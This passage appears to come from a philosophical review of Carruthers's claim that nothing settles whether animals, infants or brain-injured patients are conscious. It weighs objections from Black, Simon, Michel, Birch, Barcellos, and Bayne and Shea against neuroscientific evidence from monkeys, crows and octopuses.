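We could instead ask what I would judge if I were aware of the monkey's actual states, without imagining any change to its mind. This is closer to the comparison with neighbourhoods, since I would be like the visitor who walks around and forms an opinion. Simon reports that Carruthers begins with this version in the book, then replaces it with the one about the creature's dispositions.

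A difficulty with the earlier version is that "aware" could mean two things. I might be aware of the monkey's perceptions in the way a scientist is, by studying recordings from its brain. But then I would know them only by description, and I can't apply "this" to something I know only in that way. Or I might be aware of them as I am of my own experiences, in which case my own workspace would have to broadcast them. I would certainly judge them to be like *this*, but only because they had become experiences of mine.

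The earlier version of the condition gives the wrong answer even within one person. If I were aware of my brain's perception of a masked word, I would judge it to be like *this*. So by that condition the perception is conscious, though in fact it isn't.

Carruthers's later version avoids this mistake. The judging systems are already in my brain, and they make no judgement about the masked word because it doesn't reach them. He therefore has a good reason to place the judging systems inside the creature, since which states reach them is then a fact about that creature's mind. But a monkey has no such systems, so we have to decide where to put them. The later version can handle human unconscious perception but requires us to alter the monkey, while the earlier version leaves the monkey unchanged but lets any state qualify.

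### Does he need this condition?

Carruthers can reach his conclusion without the counterfactual about what an altered monkey would judge. In his 2017 talk, he relied instead on the point that calling a fully understood animal conscious would only give it a label. Papineau reaches a similar view, also without the counterfactual, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* He argues that, if materialism is true, science can't pinpoint one material property that constitutes being in pain, or being conscious at all. He attributes this to vagueness in our concepts of conscious properties rather than to definite facts hidden from science. Carruthers doesn't think the problem is vagueness.

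Carruthers could drop the counterfactual and say only that nobody has found a better condition. He would still need to explain why other adults are conscious, because if nothing could make it true that someone else has states like *this*, it wouldn't be true of my colleague either. He can do so by appealing to similarity, since a mind that matches mine in every relevant respect would count as conscious under any reasonable weighting.

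Black doubts that adults match one another so closely, because people differ in their cognitive capacities too. The counterfactual doesn't remove this difficulty, because we would still have to decide how much alteration is too much. Carruthers says that it fails for minds "significantly unlike our own", but the condition doesn't specify how great a difference is significant. A chimpanzee would need less alteration than a goldfish, and another person might need a little.

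According to Barcellos, one advantage of the positive argument is that it doesn't assume consciousness is all-or-nothing. Someone who thinks a monkey is somewhat conscious must still explain what makes it true that the monkey has states somewhat like *this*. The counterfactual doesn't help, because the altered monkey would judge its states to be fully like *this*. But the advantage is smaller than it looks if the argument depends on the claim that nothing settles which causal roles matter. Someone who thinks consciousness comes in degrees could reply that all the roles matter to some extent, and that the monkey's states are like *this* to the extent that they share those roles.

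The argument therefore depends less on Carruthers's own condition than on whether there is a better one. Simon's suggestion about natural kinds might provide one, as might Birch's suggestion that consciousness could turn out to be a core broadcasting mechanism shared by many animals. If either works, we don't need to know what a goldfish with human dispositions would judge.

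## Could a natural kind or a shared core mechanism supply the missing fact?

People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. They couldn't have said what made something water, but there was still a right answer. Steam was water even if nobody knew it, and a clear liquid with a different composition would not have been. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that "water" is a natural-kind term. People used the word for whatever substance filled their rivers and lakes, so chemists could discover what it applied to.

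If the word "consciousness" works as "water" does, Carruthers is wrong that nothing settles whether it applies to a salmon. Human experiences might share an underlying nature, as samples of water do, and the salmon would be conscious if some of its states had that nature too. Chemists never had to decide how closely a liquid must resemble river water to count as water, and we likewise wouldn't have to decide how closely the salmon's mind must resemble ours.

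### Two candidates

In *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers considers whether a natural kind or a shared core mechanism could supply the missing fact, and he identifies two natural kinds that might be relevant. Simon finds this possibility more plausible than the midpoint rule.

One candidate is any system that gives a mind a centre, so that many subsystems can coordinate around a single set of representations. For example, when a crow sees a cat near its nest, a single representation of the cat might guide the crow's gaze, frighten it, remind it of the last cat and set off an alarm call. In a mind without a centre, each of these systems would have to respond to whatever it detected itself.

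The other candidate is the set of attention-like networks that provide such a centre. It is narrower because it is defined by biological mechanism as well as function. We can classify eyes in the same two ways. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image, but these eyes evolved separately and differ in structure. They belong together if we classify by function, but perhaps not by biology. Similarly, a mind might have a centre that didn't depend on an attention-like network.

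Neither candidate is perfectly precise, as Simon notes, but either would make many animals definitely conscious. We would no longer need to weigh one consumer system against another. A monkey can't describe what it sees, but that wouldn't matter if its mind had the right sort of centre.

Carruthers rejects both candidates. He says that we don't use phenomenal concepts as natural-kind terms, and that neither candidate explains why consciousness seems puzzling.

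### What we mean by "this feeling"

Carruthers takes his point about natural-kind terms from Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Iron pyrites can look just like gold, but it is not gold, because it has a different composition. But if you have a feeling exactly like a toothache, you are in pain, even if the dentist finds nothing wrong with the tooth. Whether you are in pain seems to depend only on what you feel, which leaves no role for a hidden nature.

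Carruthers wrote in 2018 that we don't use our concepts of experience to refer to whatever natural kind underlies them, and that "we mean to refer just to those felt qualities themselves" (quoted in Bayne and Shea, *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, 2020).

Bayne and Shea think this is a false contrast. If I believe that my toothache is a biological state, I can intend "this" to refer to both the felt quality and a biological kind. They accept that phenomenal concepts differ from standard natural-kind concepts such as "water", because I can apply "this feeling" just by having the feeling, without evidence about my brain. But it doesn't follow that the feeling has no underlying nature, since having a pain doesn't reveal whether pain is a natural kind.

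Carruthers should agree with that much, because he writes on The Brains Blog that phenomenal concepts imply nothing about the underlying nature of the states they refer to. But he has a better reply. People intend "water" to refer to an underlying substance, so the word applies to samples they haven't met as well as those they have, which is why an astronomer can find out whether there is water on a distant moon. If people have no such intention when they think "this feeling", the concept might not extend to other members of a natural kind even if all their feelings belong to it. Carruthers's opponents therefore need to show that something else extends the concept.

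### Reference magnetism

Simon suggests that reference magnetism could supply the missing fact. According to this theory, which he takes from the philosopher Theodore Sider, words tend to refer to the more natural of the things they could refer to. A property is natural in this sense if the things that have it are really alike. For example, a child might learn the word "dog" from three dogs on her street. Everything she has said so far would also be true if "dog" meant "dog or fox", and she has no intentions about zoological kinds. She still means dogs, and a defender of the theory would say this is partly because dogs form a more natural group than dogs and foxes together.

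Phenomenal concepts might therefore refer to the most salient of the candidate natural kinds, even if Carruthers describes them correctly and nobody intends to refer to a kind. We might not know whether that kind is the class of attention-like networks that give a mind a centre or something else, such as the looping process in Block's fragile memory store. In that case, there would still be a fact about whether the salmon is conscious, but we wouldn't know it.

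If the theory is right, it probably favours animals. The consumer systems of mature humans, which Carruthers takes as his standard, seem to have little in common except that humans have them all. A system that gives a mind a centre looks more like something biologists would want to name even if there were no debate about consciousness.

But reference magnetism can't determine which of two candidates our concept refers to if they are equally natural and fit our use of the concept equally well. This may be true of the two that worry Birch, the mammalian neural mechanism and the more widespread function. One neural hypothesis he discusses identifies conscious states with activity in circuits linking the thalamus and the cortex, and this activity depends on particular cells in the cortex's fifth layer. Birds have no cortex with layers like ours, but they may well have the function, so reference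 magnetism could leave it unsettled whether crows are conscious.

Chin (2015), in a doctoral thesis at Oxford, asks what scientists should do if they find several overlapping kinds among the creatures they take to be conscious. Chin argues that different groups can legitimately use the concept of consciousness for different kinds, depending on what they want to study. For example, a neurologist might use it for the mammalian mechanism and a zoologist for the shared function. Carruthers could accept nearly all of this. If a crow is conscious in the zoologist's sense but not in the neurologist's, and neither scientist has made a mistake, there seems to be no further fact about which of them is right.

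### Does the kind have to explain the puzzle?

Carruthers also objects that neither candidate explains why consciousness puzzles us. In a passage Black quotes, he explains the puzzlement by the availability of broadcast contents to "systems for reflective higher-order awareness and discursive thought". A crow's mind may have a centre, but a crow presumably never wonders whether there could be zombies. Carruthers identifies consciousness with broadcast content largely because this explains our puzzlement, so he sees no reason to identify consciousness with a kind that doesn't explain it.

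But something can help explain why we have a thought without being part of what the thought is about. A camera helps explain why there is a photograph of a mountain on your wall, though the photograph shows only the mountain. Similarly, I couldn't be puzzled by my headache without a capacity for reflection, but the state that puzzles me may still be one that a creature without that capacity could have. Simon objects similarly to Carruthers's use of the hard-problem condition to rule out the two natural kinds.

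Carruthers would answer that we can't separate the states we call "this" from their causal roles, which include being available to reflection. But someone who thinks consciousness is a natural kind denies that all these roles are essential to it. Carruthers needs an independent reason to count availability to reflection as essential, and the fact that we need reflection to ask the question isn't one.

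### The dilemma about intentions

Carruthers's claim that phenomenal concepts don't refer to natural kinds relies on the idea that our intentions fix what those concepts refer to. Birch argues that this idea leads to a dilemma, which Barcellos reports and develops.

If intentions fix reference, the concept someone uses when they think "this feeling" about a headache seems to refer to just the kind of property that Carruthers says doesn't exist. They have in mind the headache's felt quality, which they may even think of as nonphysical. They don't have in mind nonconceptual content that a workspace has broadcast, which most people have never heard of. If intentions don't fix reference, the concept could refer to a natural kind even if nobody intends it to.

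Barcellos adds that people may not all intend to refer to the same thing. He imagines someone eating an ice cream on a beach and thinking "this is a pleasurable experience". A panpsychist might intend "this" to refer to a quality that underlies all matter, a dualist to something supernatural, and a supporter of embodied cognition to the whole body and its interactions with the world. Barcellos cites a 2010 study by Sytsma and Machery as evidence that people who talk about consciousness have pleasant and unpleasant states in mind. He thinks Carruthers relies on his own intuitions about what people mean, and that researchers should instead ask a wide range of people, including hunter-gatherers.

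Carruthers can answer the first half of the dilemma by returning to the example of water. A thirsty person in 1700 referred to H₂O without having H₂O in mind. The people on the beach could likewise all be referring to broadcast content, whatever their theories. Carruthers says something like this in *3. Reducing the Phenomenal*, where he writes that we don't use phenomenal concepts as natural-kind terms, but that the property they refer to is nevertheless globally broadcast nonconceptual content.

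But if, as this defence assumes, we can refer to broadcast content without intending to refer to it under that description, we may also be able to refer to a natural kind without intending to. Carruthers can then no longer rule out natural kinds just by pointing out that nobody has them in mind.

Carruthers sometimes says that dispositions to judge, rather than intentions, fix the reference of phenomenal concepts, though Barcellos finds his writings unclear about which view he holds. The dispositional view would avoid the dilemma as Birch states it, because someone's disposition to call a state "this" needn't depend on their theory of it. But a person's dispositions have only responded to that person's own states. To apply them to a crow, Carruthers has to ask what a crow with those dispositions would judge, which brings back all the problems of that counterfactual.

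### Content that comes in degrees

Second, Barcellos argues that Carruthers's claims contradict one another. If consciousness consists only of broadcast representations, and representation comes in degrees, as the comparison with the evolution of wings suggests, then consciousness can't be all-or-nothing.

Barcellos takes one example from Tye. The English word "meat" once meant something like "edible" and later came to mean flesh. The change may have reached London before Carlisle, and at times it was probably unclear which meaning the word had. Barcellos thinks the change was gradual for individuals too. A man in Carlisle who had always called any food "meat" might keep slipping back into the old usage and need a friend from London to correct him.

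Carruthers could object that "meat" expresses a concept, and he excludes concepts from what experience is like. So Barcellos, again following Tye, turns to cells in the visual cortex that represent a line. On a standard account, they represent the line because they respond to such lines in normal conditions, and there is no sharp boundary between normal and abnormal conditions. Barcellos also notes that Carruthers now accepts that what a state represents depends on its biological function, and such functions evolve gradually.

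If Barcellos is right, some states could be neither definitely representations nor definitely not, and Carruthers couldn't say that such a state was definitely conscious. But this may not affect adult humans. Some ancestors of birds had forelimbs that were not quite wings, yet a sparrow definitely has wings. Human visual states may be representations just as definitely. Carruthers could then keep his claim about adult humans and drop the more general claim that no state of any creature could be a borderline case.

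Someone who believes that consciousness is a natural kind can give the same reply. Bayne and Shea accept that natural kinds can have borderline cases, and think we should take seriously the possibility that consciousness has some. A kind with borderline cases can still have many clear members, and monkeys could be among them.

### Birch's core mechanism

The philosophical arguments so far leave open whether there is any suitable kind to refer to. Birch thinks there may be, and argues that Carruthers dismisses too quickly the possibility that consciousness is linked to a core broadcast mechanism that a wide range of animals definitely share.

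A workspace could combine information from perception, emotion and memory and broadcast the result without any system for speech or for thinking about one's own mind. Those abilities might be later additions that use the broadcast without changing how it works. A crow and a human might then have the same mechanism with different systems connected to it.

Carruthers treats the consumer systems as part of what human broadcasting is, so any difference in them makes an animal's broadcasting less like ours. On Birch's proposal, only some of these differences matter. A species could lack verbal report and still have the whole core mechanism. Birch also doesn't need every species to be a clear case, only enough of them to show that there are facts about consciousness beyond healthy adult humans.

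Many workspace theorists already seem to think of the theory this way. Black points out that Baars and Dehaene both believe many other animals are conscious, and that Dehaene relies heavily on animal studies to support the theory. Black takes them to mean that the workspace has a core set of functions and consumer systems that humans share with other species. He complains that Carruthers doesn't say why his own, more demanding version of the theory is better.

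Bayne and Shea describe a method researchers could use to look for such a mechanism and compare it with the study of hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from evidence such as yellow skin, fever and the patient's history. Researchers noticed that some cases came in outbreaks, while others had no obvious chain of transmission and took longer to develop. They eventually found that different viruses were responsible. Doctors can now test for a virus and use the result to correct a diagnosis based on symptoms.

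Researchers would start with signs of consciousness such as verbal report, deliberate control of behaviour and the apparent unity of experience. Another possible sign is learning that one stimulus predicts another, which seems to require awareness of both or at least to be much easier with it. Researchers would check whether these signs come and go together in humans. If they do, researchers would look for the cause, which might be a particular way of processing information that very different brains could share, or something about how neurons work or how brains develop.

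Bayne and Shea also explain how treating consciousness as a natural kind could help with animals that lack some of its signs. In everyday life people encountered nitrogen only as a gas, so they might have thought that being a gas was part of what nitrogen is. Once chemists understood nitrogen, they could see that it is a gas only because of ordinary temperatures and pressures. If we understood how consciousness produces its signs in humans, we might similarly find that verbal report depends on language and isn't needed for consciousness.

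Carruthers could accept the discovery and still resist the conclusion. Even if crows and humans shared a core mechanism, "this feeling" might refer to the mechanism alone or to the mechanism plus the human consumer systems. Birch's proposal therefore needs support from a theory of reference, such as reference magnetism or Shea's view that a concept refers to whatever explains the success of our inferences. The discovery would strengthen that support, because the more the core mechanism explained about human conscious perception, the less reason there would be to think that the concept refers to anything else.

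### Evidence from animals

Some monkeys show a contrast between seeing and merely responding that resembles blindsight in humans. Black cites a 1995 study by Cowey and Stoerig of monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys could accurately touch lights in the affected part of their visual field. But when they could also signal that there was no light, they gave that signal for lights in the same area. Black points out that the monkeys only had to tell stimuli apart, so the method doesn't require that they can think about their own minds.

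The study suggests that monkeys, like humans, have some perceptions that guide a movement without being available for other uses. Recordings from monkeys during binocular rivalry, which Carruthers himself cites, also suggest this.

Evidence from birds is especially relevant to the choice between a mammalian mechanism and a more widespread function. In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues published recordings from two carrion crows trained to report whether they had seen a faint visual stimulus. After a delay, a coloured cue showed the crow how to respond, so it couldn't prepare the movement while it waited. The researchers recorded from single cells in a part of the forebrain that has some of the functions of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Early activity mainly reflected how intense the stimulus was, and later activity predicted whether the crow would report seeing it.

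Human brain activity also tends to follow the stimulus at first and the person's report later. If the later activity in crows is a sign of broadcasting, broadcasting doesn't require a layered cortex, and the functional candidate becomes more attractive than the mammalian one. But these recordings came from one brain region, so they can't show that the information was available to many systems at once. The cells might also have been storing the crow's decision about whether there was a stimulus, rather than anything it saw.

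Fish may have a workspace in a different part of the brain than humans do. In 2023 Oryan Zacks and Eva Jablonka argued that the workspace of early vertebrates was a memory system for events, in the region that corresponds to our hippocampus. This is a hypothesis about brain evolution, not an observation of broadcasting in a fish. If it is correct, fish and humans could share a function that depends on different structures. Whether they belong to the same kind would then depend largely on whether that kind is functional or biological.

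Octopuses are much more distantly related to us. Birch describes an experiment by Crook (2021), who injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. The octopuses groomed the injured spot, but stopped when Crook gave them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid chambers where they had been injured and to prefer those where they had received the anaesthetic. Information about the injury therefore affected their grooming, what they learned about places and where they later chose to go.

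The octopus's grooming and learning are what we would expect if it had a central system that made information about injuries widely available. They don't prove that it has one, because separate systems could control each. Birch takes such experiments as good evidence that animals represent some things as good or bad for them, but says the experiments don't settle whether animals consciously feel anything.

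The case for insects is weaker. Michel remarks that a bee's brain is the size of a sesame seed, which leaves little room for broadcasting of the human kind, though he allows that a bee might have small-scale broadcasts. A supporter of the core-mechanism view would have to say whether these are smaller instances of the same mechanism or only resemble it, and their size doesn't settle that question.

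### Starting from introspection

Birch leaves it to future research to find the core mechanism. Black thinks we can already learn something about what that mechanism must do through introspection. He agrees with Carruthers that we can't deduce what an experience is like from facts about brains and functions, but he thinks we can reason from what experience is like to some of the functions it must have.

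Black observes that when you try to attend to your experience of an apple, you end up attending to the apple. He takes this to show that experiences represent things. He then argues that a state can represent something only if it is available to systems that use it to pursue goals. This connects experience with these consumer systems, but not yet with any particular ones.

Experience is also unified. You experience the present moment as following from what has just happened and leading to what you expect next. If there is a half-eaten apple on your desk, you experience its colour, shape and smell as belonging to one object, which you experience in relation to your body and everything else on the desk. Many experiences also feel good or bad, and this moves you to act. Hunger makes you look for food, and pain makes you pull away and attend to the injury.

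Black admits that people can suppress such behaviour. Putnam's "super-Spartans" have trained themselves never to show pain, but Black replies that they still feel the urge to show it. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that can't move but have feelings about the weather. Black says that these feelings still affect their later mental states, and would affect their behaviour if they became able to move.

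Black argues on these grounds that consciousness requires a unified map that guides decisions. Many animals plausibly have such a map. The functions he derives do not include speech or reflection on one's own mind, so he gives a reason to leave both out of the core.

This challenge to Carruthers is direct but limited. Black says that these functions are necessary for consciousness, not that they are sufficient. Finding that a jellyfish had no such map would therefore show that it was not conscious, which would be a fact about consciousness in a nonhuman animal. But finding the map in a crow would not show that the crow was conscious without a further argument that nothing else is required.

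Carruthers would probably deny that these functions are part of what "this feeling" means. I may have learned from experience that pain makes me pull away, without that being part of the concept. Dreams are also a difficulty, because a sleeper who dreams of falling down a staircase is having an experience that neither maps the bedroom nor guides decisions there. Black could say that a dream is still a unified map of a body in its surroundings, though an inaccurate one, and that it would guide decisions if the sleeper could move. That seems reasonable, but it loosens the required function, which makes it easier for an unconscious system to perform.

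### Which features are core?

Michel rejects Carruthers's conclusion but shares his scepticism about a core mechanism. He doubts that we could say which features of the workspace are essential to consciousness, or test our answer in animals without already knowing whether they are conscious. He also doubts that components such as attention and working memory would be definitely present or definitely absent.

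Black's proposal is one answer to the question of which features are essential, and the method that Bayne and Shea recommend might produce another. Bayne and Shea discuss the philosopher Ian Phillips's objection that researchers who start with different signs of consciousness could end up with different clusters. They reply that most researchers accept many of the same signs, and that groups with different starting points may still converge on one kind as they add more signs. They admit that the groups might instead find different kinds, the equivalents of hepatitis A and hepatitis B.

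The problem of testing animals seems less serious. Once researchers had identified the hepatitis B virus in humans, they could look for it in a chimpanzee without needing the chimpanzee to report symptoms. If we knew which mechanism was responsible for consciousness in humans, we could look for it in a crow in the same way. But the human research would have to separate the core mechanism from the consumer systems that normally accompany it, and studying only healthy adults would not be enough because they have the mechanism and the consumer systems together.

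Michel's doubt about sharp boundaries is harder to answer. Working memory varies in how much it holds, how long it holds it, and how well it resists distraction. Some species probably have a capacity that doesn't clearly count as working memory or as anything else. A core mechanism made of such components would have borderline cases too.

Borderline cases of the mechanism need not trouble Birch, who needs only enough clear cases. But if consciousness is identical to a mechanism with borderline cases, it must have them too, which Birch is willing to accept and Carruthers is not.

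## Does the argument undermine itself in the human case?

Carruthers treats the adult human mind as the one clear case of consciousness, and asks how far another mind can differ from it before there is no fact about whether that mind is conscious. But humans also differ from one another, and each human brain contains many systems outside the workspace. Black, Simon and Michel think his reasoning therefore raises the same problem about humans. If it left no facts about human consciousness, workspace theory would have nothing to explain.

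### Infants and people with brain injuries

Babies can't describe what they see, plan for tomorrow or think about their own experience. After Carruthers set out his negative argument on the blog, a reader listed adults who lack similar abilities. Someone with damage to Wernicke's area may be unable to understand or use language. Some people with prefrontal injuries may be unable to introspect. Damage to the anterior cingulate can cause akinetic mutism, in which patients are awake but hardly speak or move. The reader observed that we usually regard such people as conscious if they show any ability to perceive their surroundings.

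In a reply in the comments on *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers extended his conclusion to young children and some adults with brain damage, but he didn't say which adults. His test of what a creature would judge if it had our dispositions suggests an answer. A woman who loses her language in a stroke may still be able to attend to a headache and wonder about *this*, in which case she would count as conscious even though she can't tell anyone about it. If a patient can no longer think about her own perceptions at all, there would be no fact of the matter about whether she is conscious, as with a monkey.

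Carruthers thinks that the lack of an answer about consciousness matters no more for infants than for animals. This is harder to accept for children than for salmon, because children grow up and remember their childhoods. Suppose you remember a wasp stinging you when you were three. You cried and said that it hurt, but on Carruthers's view there may be no fact about whether it was like anything for you. He can say that your memory is conscious now, because your adult workspace broadcasts it, but that this doesn't show that the sting was conscious then. His position is consistent, but many people would find it easier to doubt the theory than to doubt that the sting hurt.

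Black thinks that an adequate theory should let scientists say when humans acquire and lose consciousness. On Carruthers's view, there is at first no fact about whether a child is conscious, and later she definitely is. The ability to think about one's own experience develops over years, so this change presumably has no exact date, and there would be a period in which nothing settles even whether there is a fact.

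The loss of consciousness matters more in medicine. Patients in a vegetative state are sometimes awake but show no sign of awareness. Minimally conscious patients show some signs, such as following a moving mirror with their eyes, but not reliably. People with total locked-in syndrome are aware but can't move. According to Black, Dehaene regards telling these conditions apart as a critical test for a theory of consciousness, and on Carruthers's interpretation, workspace theory can't pass it.

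Carruthers has a better answer than Black allows. A locked-in patient has the whole adult architecture, so she is conscious. A patient whose brain broadcasts nothing has no states of the relevant kind, so Carruthers could call her unconscious. Dehaene has proposed neural markers to distinguish vegetative from minimally conscious patients, and Carruthers could use them to find out whether a workspace is operating.

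In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues, whom Black cites, asked a woman diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis. Her brain responded much as healthy volunteers' brains did. Carruthers can agree that she understood the request and acted on it, which is what her doctors most need to know. But if a patient's workspace is only partly intact and her family asks whether she feels anything, his view implies that their question has no answer. Black admits that none of this is likely to persuade Carruthers, who has already accepted that conclusion.

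### Simon's dilemma

Infants also cause a problem for the premise that consciousness is all-or-nothing. In a passage that Simon quotes, Carruthers says that any mental state, "in humans, at any rate", is either conscious or definitely unconscious. But he also says that there is no fact about whether the baby under the mobile, who is human, is conscious.

If her seeing the mobile is not all-or-nothing, then some human states are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, and the premise is false as Carruthers states it. If her seeing it is all-or-nothing, but there is no fact about whether that state is conscious, then supporters of integrated information theory and other rival theories can say the same of their own unclear cases, and Carruthers can't hold those cases against them.

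The best reply is Simon's own suggestion, which is to restrict the premise to beings who are determinately conscious. But the restricted premise no longer applies to babies, so Carruthers can't use it to rule out that a baby is slightly conscious and becomes more so as her brain matures. Many people would find that description of infancy natural, and it would give the question about the baby an informative answer. Carruthers would have to rely on his semantic arguments alone to resist it.

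### Differences among adults

Black's more ambitious objection is that Carruthers's reasoning also leaves no fact of the matter about consciousness in healthy adults. People differ in their cognitive, perceptual and motor abilities, individually and across cultures, and these differences presumably reflect differences in how their minds work. I know that I am conscious, but broadcasting in your brain may serve somewhat different abilities from broadcasting in mine. Black argues that if there is no fact about how closely a monkey must resemble me to be conscious, there is also none about how closely you must resemble me. A reader of The Brains Blog similarly objected that we would have to stipulate a degree of similarity even for other people. Carruthers replied to another part of the comment but not to this objection.

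Carruthers can answer that healthy adults are so alike that they count as conscious on any reasonable weighting of their abilities. This works for ordinary differences in memory or self-control, but less well for extreme ones. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories, but he could still talk about what was in front of him, and nobody doubted that he was conscious.

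On the invented scoring used earlier, a man with severe amnesia might get 0.1 for memory and 1 for everything else. He reaches the threshold of 0.5 unless memory has more than about 56% of the weight. For the ape that couldn't report anything, the limit was about 44%. To say that there is a fact about the man but not about the ape, Carruthers would need a reason to think that one capacity can reasonably have half the weight but not 60%, and it is hard to see what that reason could be.

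His counterfactual test, which he thinks any fairly mature human passes, does better because it doesn't require two people to have equally good memories. The man with amnesia can already attend to an itch and think "this feeling". We don't have to imagine any change to his mind, so we don't have to decide how much change would be too much. The same is true of someone with no visual imagery, or someone who grew up in a culture that never discusses consciousness. So Black's conclusion that there would be no facts about human consciousness at all is too strong.

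But this reply gives a special role to the ability to think about one's own experiences. If the man counts as conscious because he has that ability, his other differences from us don't matter. The differences between humans and monkeys in memory, planning and inhibition shouldn't matter either, though Carruthers uses them to argue that similarity to humans has no single scale. Carruthers could say that reflective thought doesn't make a state conscious and settles only whether the question of consciousness has an answer. He would then need to explain why it settles even that, since he also holds that nothing in our use of phenomenal concepts fixes a boundary.

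Black expects Carruthers to appeal to testimony instead. Adults can tell us about their experiences, and scientists can find out which capacities these people share. Black replies that scientists must also know which humans are *not* conscious, because otherwise they can't tell what the theory has to explain. Black thinks a theory of consciousness might apply only to humans, but that it must apply to all of them.

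Carruthers doesn't need any unconscious people, because workspace theorists mostly compare different states of the same person. Someone who sees a word on one trial and misses it on the next provides both sides of the comparison. But he does need some of the states of conscious people to be definitely unconscious.

### Small broadcasts in the human brain

Michel argues that Carruthers may not be entitled to those states. A bee's brain might sometimes broadcast information on a small scale, and Carruthers says that there is no fact about whether a bee is conscious. But a human brain also has very many small-scale broadcasts. Michel's examples are the dorsal visual stream, which guides your hand to a cup, and the upper midbrain. Is there a fact about whether these broadcasts have any consciousness of their own?

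Michel says that if local processing in humans is definitely unconscious, we should be able to apply the same reasoning to the bee, so there is a fact about whether the bee is conscious. If there is no fact about whether the local processing is conscious, nobody can say that humans perceive anything unconsciously. The masking experiments compare local processing with conscious perception, and Michel thinks they no longer support workspace theory if we can't call the local processing unconscious.

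Carruthers counts dorsal signals as unconscious. They never set off ignition, so they fall definitely below the human threshold. But a bee's signals never set off human ignition either, so he needs another difference between the two kinds of signal.

Carruthers's counterfactual test distinguishes dorsal signals in humans from signals in a bee. Your brain already contains the systems you use to judge your own experiences, and dorsal signals fail the test because they don't reach those systems. A bee has no such systems, so the test gives no result for its signals.

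Michel could reply that this shows only that the dorsal signals are no part of *your* experience. He wants to know whether they sustain an experience of their own, as if a bee were living in your head. Suppose a surgeon moved a small circuit from a human midbrain into a bee, where it went on working exactly as before. By Carruthers's test, its states were definitely unconscious before the operation, but there is no fact of the matter about them afterwards. Carruthers holds that consciousness depends on where a signal goes, yet the circuit's signals would reach the same local systems throughout. The circuit would lose only neighbours that never received those signals.

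Carruthers could instead accept that there is no fact about whether local broadcasts have their own consciousness. Much of the support for workspace theory would survive, though Michel thinks it would vanish. Suppose a participant in a masking experiment is shown a word and says she saw nothing. Researchers can still explain that the word was not part of her experience because it never reached her workspace, whatever we decide to say about local broadcasts in her midbrain. The experiments would still support the claim that a *person's* experience consists of what her workspace broadcasts.

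Carruthers would lose part of his case against rival theories. He rejects Merker's theory, which places consciousness in the brainstem, partly because it counts too much unconscious perception as conscious. But if there is no fact about whether the small broadcasts in the upper midbrain, which is part of the brainstem, are conscious, Carruthers can't say Merker gets the facts wrong. He makes the same objection to Block's theory, and that objection would be weaker too.

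He therefore has good reason to keep saying that the human states are definitely unconscious, but this has consequences for animals. A monkey also has a dorsal stream, which guides its hand much as ours does. If the human signals are definitely unconscious, it is natural to think that the monkey's are too. When Carruthers recommended studying such networks in other species, he noted only that their outputs "are unconscious in ourselves". Saying the same of the monkey's would commit him to some facts about consciousness in animals, though only negative ones. A creature whose whole mind worked like our dorsal stream would then be definitely unconscious. His conclusion that there is no fact of the matter would apply only to creatures that had something more like a workspace.

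### Evidence from monkeys

Carruthers uses recordings from monkeys to support workspace theory, which seems awkward because he thinks there is no fact about whether monkeys are conscious. When a reader of the blog mentioned research suggesting that ignition has more to do with reporting an experience than with having it, Carruthers accepted that one electrical signal might reflect preparation to respond. But he said there was plenty of other evidence that contents must reach the prefrontal cortex to be conscious, and singled out *Neuronal Discharges and Gamma Oscillations Explicitly Reflect Visual Consciousness* (Panagiotaropoulos, Deco and colleagues, 2012).

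The researchers recorded from 577 cells in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques. They used flash suppression, a more controlled relative of binocular rivalry. The monkey looked at a spot, and then a picture appeared to one eye for a second. In control trials, this picture vanished and a different one appeared to the other eye. In the main trials, the first picture stayed when the second appeared. People shown this sequence stop seeing the first picture for at least a second, though it is still in front of one eye. Both kinds of trial should therefore look the same, but only the main trials have an unseen picture that competes with the visible one.

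Kapoor (2016), in *Neurophysiological investigation of the lateral prefrontal cortex*, reports that only a minority of the cells preferred one picture to the other in the control trials. About 58% of these also responded differently in the main trials depending on which picture was dominant, as did about 89% of those with the strongest preferences. The proportion is about 90% in the temporal lobe but only 20 to 25% in the primary visual cortex, where most cells respond to what is in front of the eyes whether or not it is dominant.

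Carruthers's summary oversimplifies the finding, since many selective cells did not follow the dominant picture. When the researchers pooled the activity at each recording site, they also found weak traces of the hidden picture.

The monkeys didn't have to report anything and received juice just for keeping their eyes on the spot (Panagiotaropoulos, Kapoor and Logothetis 2013, *Desynchronization and rebound of beta oscillations*). To check that suppression worked, the researchers trained another monkey to pull a different lever for each picture. They also found that a slower rhythm in the same parts of the prefrontal cortex, which they associate with the control of behaviour, changed in the same way whichever picture was dominant. The cells' selective firing was therefore not just part of a general reaction to the change.

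If there is no fact about whether a monkey consciously sees the dominant picture, these recordings can't show that conscious contents reach its prefrontal cortex. Carruthers claims only that they show a form of access-consciousness, and he thinks we can generalise from this to access-consciousness elsewhere. "Access-consciousness" is Block's term for information being available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, whether or not there is anything it is like to have it.

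That is a reasonable defence. Surgeons can learn how human heart valves close by studying a pig's, because the valves work alike. Researchers can likewise use monkeys to study how information becomes available in a human brain. They still need human participants to connect that availability with experience, because only humans can tell us what they saw. Black argues that much of the standard evidence for workspace theory would be lost if the workspace were defined by abilities that only humans have. With this defence, Carruthers can keep the animal studies as evidence about mechanisms and give up only the claims about what the animals experience.

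The defence is weaker if the human evidence is in dispute. In 2014 Frässle and colleagues showed people patterns moving in opposite directions, one to each eye. The eyes tend to follow whichever direction the viewer sees, so the researchers could tell what people saw without asking them. As *The No-Report Paradigm* explains, the researchers proposed that earlier studies had found prefrontal activity because participants had to report their experiences, not because those experiences had changed.

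Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, replied that the monkeys' prefrontal cells followed the dominant image even though the monkeys reported nothing. *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* later described similar results when the dominant image changed without any change in what the monkeys were shown. The researchers could tell from the activity of prefrontal cells which image was dominant on a single trial.

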